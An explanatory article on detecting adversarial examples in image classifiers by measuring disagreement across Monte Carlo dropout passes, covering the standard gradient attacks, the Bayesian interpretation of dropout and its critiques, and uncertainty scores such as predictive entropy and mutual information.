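# Detecting adversarial examples by the disagreement of dropout-sampled networks

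## Adversarial examples and the idea of asking many networks

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a neural network misclassifies it, while a person still sees the original class. Most of the research uses images. An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes a label using a large set of internal numbers, the weights, which training adjusts until the labels are right on a collection of known examples. One proposed way to detect adversarial examples is to run the network on an input many times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and to distrust the input if the runs disagree. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, and Li and Gal, in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, both proposed this method in March 2017. It relies on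 dropout, a common training technique, and a network that already uses dropout needs no retraining.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Part of their evidence came from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. When they added random noise until a person could hardly read the digits, the classifier still got 51% of them right. When they calculated the changes instead of drawing them at random, the network got none right, even though the changes had only about one sixteenth of the strength of the noise. The damage therefore depends far more on the pattern of the change than on its size. A person still reads a 7 with a faint grey speckle over it as a 7, but the network may label it a 3.

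Adversarial images can still fool a network after being printed and photographed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* with an office printer and a phone, and found that a large fraction of the photographed images still got a wrong label. The problem persists after more than a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from the observation that adversarial examples fool networks.

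### Why high confidence proves little

The last step of a digit classifier, the softmax, turns ten raw scores (logits) into ten numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Researchers read these as class probabilities, for example 0.95 for a 7, 0.03 for a 1 and 0.02 shared among the other digits. The label is the class with the largest number, and that number is the network's confidence.

Rejecting inputs with low confidence often fails to stop adversarial examples, because the network gives them the wrong label with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of MNIST digits by a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour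 pictures in ten classes, a smaller shift produced an error rate of 87.15%, and the wrong labels had an average probability of 96.6%.

Ordinary training does not prevent this. It raises the probability of the right class on the training images but does not determine the ten numbers on images unlike those. The numbers must also add up to 1 for any input, so even a picture that belongs to none of the classes gets a full set of probabilities.

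### Measuring and making the changes

The change an attacker makes to an image is called the perturbation, and papers report its size in one of three ways. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines them for pixel values between 0 and 1. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit on L∞ restricts how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change.

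These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.25 gives an L∞ distance of 0.25 and an L2 distance of 7. Turning 32 black pixels white gives an L∞ distance of 1, the maximum, but an L2 distance of only 5.7. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches human perception exactly.

Most attacks use the gradient. In training, the gradient gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the network's error; an attacker computes the effect of a small change in each pixel instead. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

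$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the weights and $J$ the error. Each pixel moves by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the error. A linear model is the easiest place to see why such small steps can do so much harm. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel moves by only $\varepsilon$.

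Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method (BIM) replaces the single step with many small ones, recomputing the gradient after each and clipping every pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Feinman and colleagues tested two versions. BIM-A stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-B continues and pushes the image well into the wrong class. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started it from random points within the allowed range. They tried 100,000 starting points for each of several test images and ended with very similar errors, which is why they regard PGD as about the strongest attack possible using only gradients.

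The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) keeps the number of altered pixels small. It is a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. At each step, JSMA changes the pixels that most raise the probability of the chosen class while lowering the probabilities of the other classes. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, reached the chosen class on MNIST 97% of the time while altering 4% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784.

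The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) is slower and more exact. In its L2 version it searches for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$$

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original. The second is a penalty that falls as the logit of the chosen class overtakes all the others, and a search over $c$ balances the two so that the label flips with little change to the input. A further setting, $\kappa$, makes the chosen class win by a margin, which lets the attacker produce high-confidence misclassifications. The attack also comes in L0 and L∞ versions. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, measured a mean L2 distance for the L2 attack of 2.05 on an undefended MNIST network and 0.169 on a CIFAR-10 one, where the change is too small to see.

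### Dropout, and the detector

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, in which a large network fits accidental features of its training images and then does worse on new ones. Each training step sets the outputs of a new random share of the network's internal units, often half, to zero. This keeps training from producing weights that work only when certain units are active together. The pattern of active and inactive units is called a dropout mask.

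Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. They keep every unit and multiply the weights by the fraction of units kept during training, so that later layers receive inputs of about the same average size as before. The network then gives the same ten probabilities every time for the same image.

The detector leaves dropout on. Each random mask produces a slightly different network with its own concrete set of weights, a weight sample, and a Bayesian reading of dropout treats these as draws from the weights that the training data leave plausible. A layer of 100 units alone has 2^100 possible masks, about 10^30. The procedure runs as follows:

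1. Pass the image through the network a fixed number of times with dropout on, drawing a new mask each time.
2. Record the class probabilities from each pass.
3. Reduce them to one score for how much the passes differ (the predictive spread).
4. Flag the image as adversarial if the score exceeds a threshold; otherwise accept the label.

Suppose five passes on a clean 7 give the correct class probabilities of 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.98. The score is then close to zero. On an altered 7, three passes might put the probability of a 3 near 0.9, while the most likely class is 7 in the fourth pass and 2 in the fifth. This disagreement produces a high score, whereas with dropout off the network might well have labelled the image a 3 with no sign of trouble.

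Feinman and colleagues ran 50 passes and used the variance of the probabilities as the score. Li and Gal ran 10 and used predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the averaged probabilities spread over the classes. Predictive entropy rises when the passes disagree, but also when each pass spreads its probability over several classes. The number of passes seems to matter little. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Feinman's detector for their 2017 paper, found it insensitive to the number of passes above 20, and used 30. The extra computation can also be modest, because Feinman's networks had dropout only in their last few layers, so the output of the earlier layers is the same on every pass and needs computing only once.

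A defender can set the threshold using only clean images. Several rival detectors of the time were networks trained on examples of attacks, and Feinman's group objected that such a detector covers only the attacks it was trained on.

The two founding papers had different aims. Feinman and his co-authors, most of them at the security company Symantec, wanted to build a detector, and they combined the dropout score with a measure of how far an image lies from the training data. Li and Gal mainly wanted a better way to train dropout networks, and they used adversarial images to test the resulting uncertainty. They applied FGSM to an image of a 7 at increasing strength. The ordinary network confidently mislabeled the image while it still looked like a 7. The dropout networks also mislabeled it, but with high entropy. Li and Gal called these results initial and wrote that adversarial inputs needed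 much more research.

### Scoring a detector

Li and Gal's 7 also shows the difference between classifying an adversarial image correctly and detecting it. The dropout networks gave the image the wrong label, but they could still detect it because their high entropy marked it as suspect. Detection doesn't recover the right label, but it lets the system refuse the input or send it to a person. This is weaker protection than correct classification, and according to Carlini and Wagner (2017), researchers turned to it because no defence had managed to classify adversarial images correctly.

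At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of untampered inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so interpreting a detection rate requires knowing the false positive rate at the same threshold. For a different type of detector on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that catching 70% of adversarial images meant flagging 40% of clean ones, and they considered that alone a failure. Even a low false positive rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Among 10,000 clean images and 10 adversarial ones, a detector with a 5% false positive rate raises about 500 false alarms and catches at most 10 adversarial images.

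Many papers report ROC-AUC instead, which does not depend on one threshold. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC is the area under that curve, and it equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless at low false positive rates. If every adversarial example scores higher than 90% of clean images and lower than the other 10%, the AUC is 0.9, but at a false positive rate of 5% the detector catches nothing. The AUC also depends on which inputs count as clean. Feinman's comparison group contained both normal images and images with random noise of the same size as the attacks, which is a harder test than normal images alone.

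All of these figures depend on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper distinguishes three cases:

| Attacker | Knowledge of the detector |
|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Does not know that a detector exists |
| Limited-knowledge | Knows the design and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data |
| Perfect-knowledge | Knows the design and all the parameters |

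Even a zero-knowledge attacker may have every weight of the classifier, but has no reason to keep the detector's score low. An attack that does target the score is called adaptive. An attacker with limited knowledge usually trains a substitute network in the same way on other data, attacks it, and relies on transfer, meaning that an adversarial example made against one network often fools another. Papernot and colleagues had earlier classified attackers in more detail by their knowledge of the classifier itself, from those with the training data and all the weights to those who can only collect pairs of inputs and outputs.

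The dropout detector has no weights of its own, so an attacker who has the classifier's weights and knows the detector's design can compute its score. The only thing the attacker doesn't know is which dropout masks will be drawn at prediction time, and they can draw as many masks of the same kind as they like.

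## How dropout produces samples of a network's weights

Training gives a network one set of weights, but many other sets would label the training images about as well. Bayesian statistics represents this uncertainty with a probability distribution over weights. A detector based on disagreement needs samples from that distribution. The justification for using dropout to draw them is a mathematical argument from 2015 that researchers still dispute.

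### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $D$ for the training images and their labels. The prior $p(\theta)$ is a distribution that expresses what one assumes about the weights before seeing any data. Li and Gal use a common choice, a normal distribution centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct labels. For a classifier, it is the product of the softmax probabilities of the right class over all training images. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after taking the data into account:

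$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

To classify a new image $x$, one averages the class probabilities over the posterior, which gives the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

Both integrals run over every possible setting of the weights. They have exact solutions in linear regression with normal noise, but a network's output is not linear in its weights, so the integrals generally have no exact formula. Brute force is also infeasible. The network on which Li and Gal tested adversarial digits has three hidden layers of 1,000 units and about 2.8 million weights. Trying only two values for each weight would mean evaluating 2^2,800,000 networks.

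### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into an optimisation. One picks a family of distributions $q(\theta)$ that are easy to sample from and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\theta \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(\theta) - \log p(\theta \mid D)\big]$$

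It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The formula contains the unknown posterior, but by Bayes' rule $\log p(\theta \mid D)$ equals $\log p(D \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta) - \log p(D)$, and the troublesome $\log p(D)$ is the same for every $q$. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\theta)\big)$$

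Statisticians call this quantity the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because it never exceeds $\log p(D)$, the log of the "evidence". The expected log-likelihood is high when weights drawn from $q$ label the training images well. The KL divergence from the prior keeps $q$ from concentrating on the single best-fitting set of weights.

### The dropout mask as an approximate posterior

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that ordinary dropout training already optimises this objective, approximately, for one particular family $q$. Let $M_i$ be the weight matrix that training finds for layer $i$. For each unit feeding into the layer, draw a Bernoulli variable, a number that is 1 with probability $p_i$ (the unit stays) and 0 otherwise. Collect these numbers in the mask $z_i$ and set

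$$W_i = M_i \,\mathrm{diag}(z_i)$$

Dropout zeroes every column of $M_i$ that belongs to a dropped unit. If a layer has the single row of weights (2, −1, 3) and the mask is (1, 0, 1), the sampled row is (2, 0, 3). The approximate posterior $q$ is the distribution of weights this produces, and training adjusts it by changing the matrices $M_i$.

The expected log-likelihood under $q$ has no formula either, so Gal and Ghahramani estimate it with a single random mask per training image. Their approximation of the KL term is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Leaving aside a similar term for the biases (the constants added to each unit's input), the loss for a classifier with $N$ training images is then

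$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \hat\theta_n) \;+\; \sum_i \frac{p_i\, l^2}{2N}\,\|M_i\|^2$$

where $\hat\theta_n$ is the set of weights left by the mask for image $n$, and $l$ sets how tightly the prior holds the weights near zero. This is the standard dropout loss plus weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. On this reading, an engineer who trained a network in the usual way has carried out variational inference without intending to.

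### Drawing the samples

Averaging over $T$ masks gives an estimate of the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \hat\theta_t), \qquad \hat\theta_t \sim q(\theta)$$

Gal and Ghahramani named this Monte Carlo dropout, or MC dropout. Normal prediction instead turns dropout off and runs the network once on averaged weights. Because the network is nonlinear, its output at the average weights is not the average of the sampled networks' outputs.

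The theory assumes dropout before every weight layer. Image classifiers often have it only near the end, and the convolutional network that Gal and Ghahramani trained on MNIST had it only before the last fully connected layer. Layers without dropout have the same weights in every sample, so the spread of the predictions doesn't include uncertainty about those weights.

The dropout rate, the share of units dropped, normally stays at its training value. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.5 for MNIST, 0.1 or 0.2 for regression networks with 1,024 units per layer, and 0.05 or 0.005 for networks with only 50 units. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, recommends large networks for good uncertainty estimates and notes that they need higher rates. Many users choose the rate that gives the best accuracy, which may not be the best rate for detection. For example, *Bayesian classification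 of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports a grid search in which accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and its final network uses 12.5%.

Only the dropout layers should go back into training mode. Many image networks also contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each unit's output to a standard mean and variance. During training these layers calculate the mean and variance from the current batch of images, and at prediction time they use stored averages. Common software libraries control both kinds of layer with one switch, so the easiest way to turn dropout on also makes the normalisation layers use batch statistics. An image's output then depends on the other images in its batch, which has nothing to do with uncertainty about the weights. If a batch contained only adversarial images, the layers would rescale it using its own unusual statistics.

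Studies usually run between 10 and 100 passes. With $T$ passes, the standard error of an averaged class probability is at most $0.5/\sqrt{T}$, or about 0.16 for 10 passes and 0.05 for 100. Gal and Ghahramani found that 10 passes gave a reasonable estimate of the mean and uncertainty in regression, though they ran 1,000 to draw smooth plots.

The method stores no extra weights, whereas variational methods that learn a separate mean and variance for each weight double the number of parameters. It needs $T$ passes per image instead of one. Gal and Ghahramani point out that passes run in parallel take no longer than one, but this holds only while the hardware can run them all at once. In *Risk-Aware Planning by Confidence Estimation using Deep Learning-Based Perception* (2019), running time barely changed up to five passes, the limit of the graphics processor, and rose significantly beyond that.

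### The average and the spread

The posterior predictive distribution averages the outputs of the passes, which discards the disagreement that the detector needs. Suppose every pass on one image gives a 3 and a 7 a probability of 0.5 each. On another image, half the passes give the 3 a probability of 1 and the other half give the 7 a probability of 1. The posterior predictive distribution is 0.5 and 0.5 for both images, but the weight samples agree completely on the first, which might be an ambiguous scrawl, and disagree on the second. Computing the predictive spread therefore requires keeping the individual outputs. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), an astronomy paper, uses the mean over the passes as the prediction and the variance as a separate measure of uncertainty.

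Gal and Ghahramani illustrated this spread by rotating an image of a 1 in twelve steps and running 100 passes at each step. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. Across the passes on the upright digit, all the scores for a 1 were higher than all the scores for the other classes. Around the middle of the rotation, the scores overlapped, and the softmax probabilities of a single class could range from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

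### Is it a posterior?

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that duplicating the whole training set does not change the dropout distribution. Osband had already raised this objection in 2016. Duplication has no effect because dropout training minimises an average over the data, and that average stays the same. Osband et al. call their result somewhat contrived, and it assumes a fixed weight penalty, whereas the variational objective divides the penalty by $N$, the number of training examples.

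A model with a single weight shows that the problem remains even with the correct scaling. Every input is 1, the answers average 2 with noise of variance 1, and the weight has a standard normal prior. After $N$ examples, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, which is 0.1 for 99 examples and 0.01 for 9,999. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the linear-regression formulas in *Deep Insights* give a trained weight of $2N/(N+1)$. Each weight sample is then either 0 or nearly 2, with equal probability, so the samples' standard deviation stays close to 1 however many examples the model is trained on.

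Gal proposes learning the dropout rate from the data. *Deep Insights* proves that, for linear regression, the best rate falls to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity, so the approximate posterior shrinks to a point, as it should. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) made learning the rate practical for deep networks by replacing the mask's zeros and ones with values in between, so that gradient descent can adjust the rate along with the weights. They concede that a fixed rate is a kind of degeneracy, because the network can then reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which worsens the fit. In their test on a noisy straight line, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The epistemic uncertainty, which is the part that more data can reduce, also fell.

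Learning the dropout rate is only a partial fix. Osband and colleagues note that it guarantees nothing about the remaining error or how fast that error disappears. In one of the thesis experiments, the ELBO was higher at a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, although the network without dropout predicted new data better. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes standard MC dropout as keeping a rate that the user chose.

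A more technical objection, raised by Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, is that the KL divergence between the dropout distribution and a normal prior is undefined, so strictly speaking there is nothing to minimise. The dropout distribution puts all its probability on a finite set of points, one for each mask, while a normal prior gives any such set a probability of zero. Gal and Ghahramani had worked around this by replacing each point with a very narrow normal distribution, and Gal's thesis instead restricted the prior to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both workarounds lead to the same objective once one subtracts a constant that grows without limit, and that this objective has the same gradients as ordinary dropout training. The procedure is therefore better justified, but they leave open whether its result is a sensible approximation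 of the posterior.

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is not. They fitted a regression model with ten weights, for which the exact posterior is known. Dropout allows 2^10 = 1,024 versions of this model, and none of them was the true one, so the true model had probability zero. This is less damaging than it sounds, because any continuous posterior also gives each single point a probability of zero, although it gives the true weights a positive density. Their stronger argument is that the 1,024 versions are always the trained weights with various entries set to zero, whatever the data imply about the weights. Le Folgoc and colleagues propose that dropout instead fits a model in which the user assumes in advance that units are missing at random. Training then finds one best value for each weight and learns nothing about which units are missing.

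Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the spread grows with distance from the training data. Gal and Ghahramani fitted networks to atmospheric carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa and extended the predictions past the last reading. The spread grew with distance in a network of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It stayed bounded in a network of tanh units, whose output levels off. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) also used rectified linear units and left a gap in the middle of the training data. The uncertainty from two Bayesian reference methods rose inside the gap, but the dropout spread was nearly the same everywhere. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points, the dropout network made large errors in the region without training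 data, but its spread was no larger there.

A detector does not need an accurate posterior as long as tampered images score higher than clean ones. If the spread is too wide by the same factor on every image, the ranking and the ROC-AUC do not change. A spread that does not increase where it should would harm detection far more, although Djupskås and colleagues observed this in small regression networks, not in image classifiers.

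### Why the KL objective understates uncertainty

Variational inference minimizes the log ratio of $q$ to the posterior, averaged over draws from $q$. This penalizes $q$ heavily for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for missing a region where the posterior is high. For example, suppose the posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks and $q$ can form only one. If $q$ matches one peak exactly, the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $q$ stretches over both peaks, it also covers the empty space between them, which can make the divergence much larger. In that case the best $q$ leaves out half of the plausible weights, and networks drawn from it agree with each other too much.

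This bias and the failure to narrow can occur together. The fixed dropout rate keeps some noise in the weights no matter how much data there is, while the KL objective favours trained weights for which that noise has little effect on the predictions.

Li and Gal replaced the KL divergence with the alpha-divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable number $\alpha$. For two distributions $p$ (here the posterior) and $q$ it is

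$$D_\alpha[p \,\|\, q] = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left(1 - \int p(\theta)^{\alpha}\, q(\theta)^{1-\alpha}\, d\theta\right)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the KL divergence of ordinary variational inference. As it approaches 1, it becomes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the posterior and so punishes $q$ for missing a likely region. A value of 0.5 is a compromise. After some approximations, their training loss uses $K$ masks for each image:

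$$-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{n}\log\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y_n \mid x_n, \hat\theta_k)^{\alpha} \;+\; \text{weight decay}$$

Suppose a network gives the correct class of a training image a probability of 0.9 under one dropout mask and 0.1 under another. The ordinary objective averages the two negative log-probabilities, which gives a loss of 1.20. The objective with $\alpha = 1$ averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which gives a loss of 0.69. If both masks gave 0.5, the loss would be 0.69 under either objective. Ordinary training therefore pushes the masks towards agreement, while training with $\alpha = 1$ allows one mask to be wrong as long as another is right.

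The change needs only a few lines of code, but every training step takes $K$ passes, and with $K = 1$ the method is ordinary dropout. Li and Gal mostly used $K = 10$. On MNIST, $\alpha = 0.5$ did better than the ordinary objective in a small fully connected network, but in a convolutional network the ordinary objective did as well as $\alpha = 0.5$ and better than $\alpha = 1$. The new loss keeps the same masks at the same fixed rate, so Osband's and Le Folgoc's objections still apply. In their adversarial test, Li and Gal compared networks trained with $\alpha$ at 0, 0.5 and 1.

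### Ensembles and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Dropout is the cheapest of three common ways to draw several networks.

| Method | What one sample is | Training | Sets of weights to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | A random mask on shared weights | One run | One |
| Ensemble | A separately trained network | One run per sample | One per sample |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One stop on a long random path through the space of weights | Many gradient calculations per sample | One per sample |

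The members of an ensemble start from different random weights, and in the bootstrap version each also trains on a different random resampling of the data. They agree where the data determine the answer and can differ elsewhere. Dropout samples all come from the same trained matrices, which limits how much their errors can differ. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled dropout networks trained from different random starts, the spread was no longer flat, and the combined uncertainty rose in the gap much as it did in the Bayesian reference methods.

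An ensemble is not automatically Bayesian, because all its members may agree in a region without data. Osband and colleagues add a fixed random function to each member and train the sum on slightly noisy data. In linear models with normal noise, this yields exact draws from the posterior. The drawback of any ensemble is the computing resources it needs. In the 2019 study *Risk-Aware Planning by Confidence Estimation using Deep Learning-Based Perception*, bootstrapped networks took orders of magnitude longer to run than dropout because the processor had to read each network's weights from memory. The bootstrapped networks also made little difference to the study's measure of surprise.

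Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples the posterior without choosing a family $q$. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. With a random momentum $r$, the total energy is

$$H(\theta, r) = -\log p(D \mid \theta) - \log p(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|r\|^2$$

The algorithm draws a random momentum and follows the ball's motion from the current weights for many small steps, using the gradient at each one. It then accepts the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}})$ and otherwise keeps the old one. This probability depends only on the difference in energy, so the intractable $p(D)$ cancels. In the long run, the chain visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

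Each of those small steps needs a gradient over the whole training set, and successive samples can be so similar that the chain has to run for a long time. Djupskås and colleagues could use a version of HMC as a reference because their networks were tiny. Li and Gal call HMC the gold standard for Bayesian neural networks. In their regression experiments, which used one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units, the best dropout networks matched HMC's test likelihood on some datasets.

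## Measures of disagreement and what each one detects

Researchers have used several formulas to turn the class probabilities from $T$ dropout passes into a single score. Some of these formulas give high scores to badly written but unaltered digits even when the passes agree.

### The formulas

Write $p_{t,k}$ for the probability that pass $t$ gives to class $k$, $p_t$ for the whole set of probabilities from that pass, and $\bar p_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,k}$ for the average over the passes. The softmax variance measures how far each class probability strays from its average, and adds this up over the classes:

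$$V = \sum_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \big(p_{t,k} - \bar p_k\big)^2$$

Carlini and Wagner used this sum when they rebuilt the dropout detector, while Feinman and colleagues took the mean over the classes. Both scores rank images in the same order and so have the same ROC-AUC, but the threshold for the sum is the threshold for the mean multiplied by the number of classes. Carlini and Wagner's threshold of 0.02 on MNIST, which has ten classes, corresponds to 0.002 on Feinman's scale.

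Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

The entropy of the averaged prediction is zero when the average puts all its probability on one class. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when the average spreads its probability evenly across them. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes and 2.303 nats for ten.

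Expected entropy reverses the order of the two steps. It takes the entropy of each pass first and then averages. Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sum_k p_{t,k} \log \frac{p_{t,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

The expression on the right is the average KL divergence of each pass from the mean of all passes. It is zero only if every pass gives the same probabilities.

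The variation ratio depends only on which class each pass rates most likely, not on the probabilities themselves. If $f$ of the $T$ passes pick the most common class, the score is $1 - f/T$. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, computed this ratio, predictive entropy and mutual information for four kinds of Bayesian neural network, including MC dropout. All three scores were much higher on MNIST digits altered with a version of FGSM than on the unaltered test set.

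The variation ratio is coarse because it counts only votes. With ten passes and ten classes, it can take only ten values, from 0 to 0.9. If the probability of the digit 3 varies between 0.6 and 0.99 across passes, the ratio stays at 0 because 3 is always the most likely class. Some implementations draw a random label from each pass's probabilities instead of taking the most likely class. With many passes, that version approaches one minus the largest averaged probability, so it also rises when the passes all give similar, uncertain predictions.

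The variance computed from $T$ passes is on average too low by a fraction $1/T$ of the true value, because the same passes also determine the mean. The shortfall is 10% for 10 passes and 2% for 50, so a threshold set with 50 passes is a little too high for a detector that runs 10.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Uncertainty about a label can have two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the input itself: a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 stays ambiguous however many digits the network has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data can reduce, comes from not knowing the right weights. Rearranging the definition of mutual information gives a way to separate them:

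$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Fixing the weights removes uncertainty about them, so the remaining entropy should come from the input. Expected entropy is the average of this remaining entropy over the weight samples. Subtracting it from the total entropy gives the part that comes from differences between the samples.

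Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued that a detector should use the epistemic part of the uncertainty, because clean but ambiguous images also have high predictive entropy and would set off false alarms. They suspected that earlier work had missed this problem because its test images included too few ambiguous ones. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and Smith and Gal with popularising it, and still describes it as standard.

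### A worked example

Take a problem with two classes and run four passes on each of three inputs:

- An ambiguous input gets (0.55, 0.45) from every pass.
- A disputed input gets (0.95, 0.05) from two passes and (0.05, 0.95) from the other two.
- A confidently wrong input gets (0.99, 0.01) from every pass, although the second class is the right one.

The scores, with entropies and mutual information in nats, are:

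| Input | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Summed variance | Variation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disputed | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.5 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the disputed input, the averaged probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.6931. Each pass has an entropy of 0.1985, and the difference is 0.4946. Every probability lies 0.45 from its average, so each class has a variance of 0.2025, which is also the score on Feinman's scale. The variances of the two classes sum to 0.405.

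Predictive entropy differs by only 0.005 between the ambiguous and the disputed input, so any practical threshold that flags one also flags the other. Mutual information and variance separate them completely. The variation ratio also separates them here, but it is unreliable when two classes are nearly tied. If the passes on an ambiguous input alternated between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), the variation ratio would be 0.5, the same as for the disputed input, while the summed variance would be only 0.0002.

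Mutual information also measures how much the true label would reveal about the weights. If the disputed input turns out to belong to the first class, the two weight samples that gave this class a probability of 0.95 become 19 times as plausible as the two that gave it 0.05. The ambiguous input's label would not favour any sample, because each gave that label the same probability. In active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label next, mutual information is used to choose the examples whose labels would reveal the most about the weights.

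No score flags the confidently wrong input, because detection by disagreement depends on the samples failing in different ways. Here all four samples make the same mistake with the same confidence, so the scores are exactly those of a clean image that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence.

### The upper limit on mutual information

Expected entropy is never negative, so mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy:

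$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t) \le H(\bar p)$$

If the averaged probabilities are (0.99, 0.01), mutual information is at most 0.056, whatever the individual passes look like. The summed variance is at most $1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2 = 0.0198$, and at most 2% of the passes can vote for the second class.

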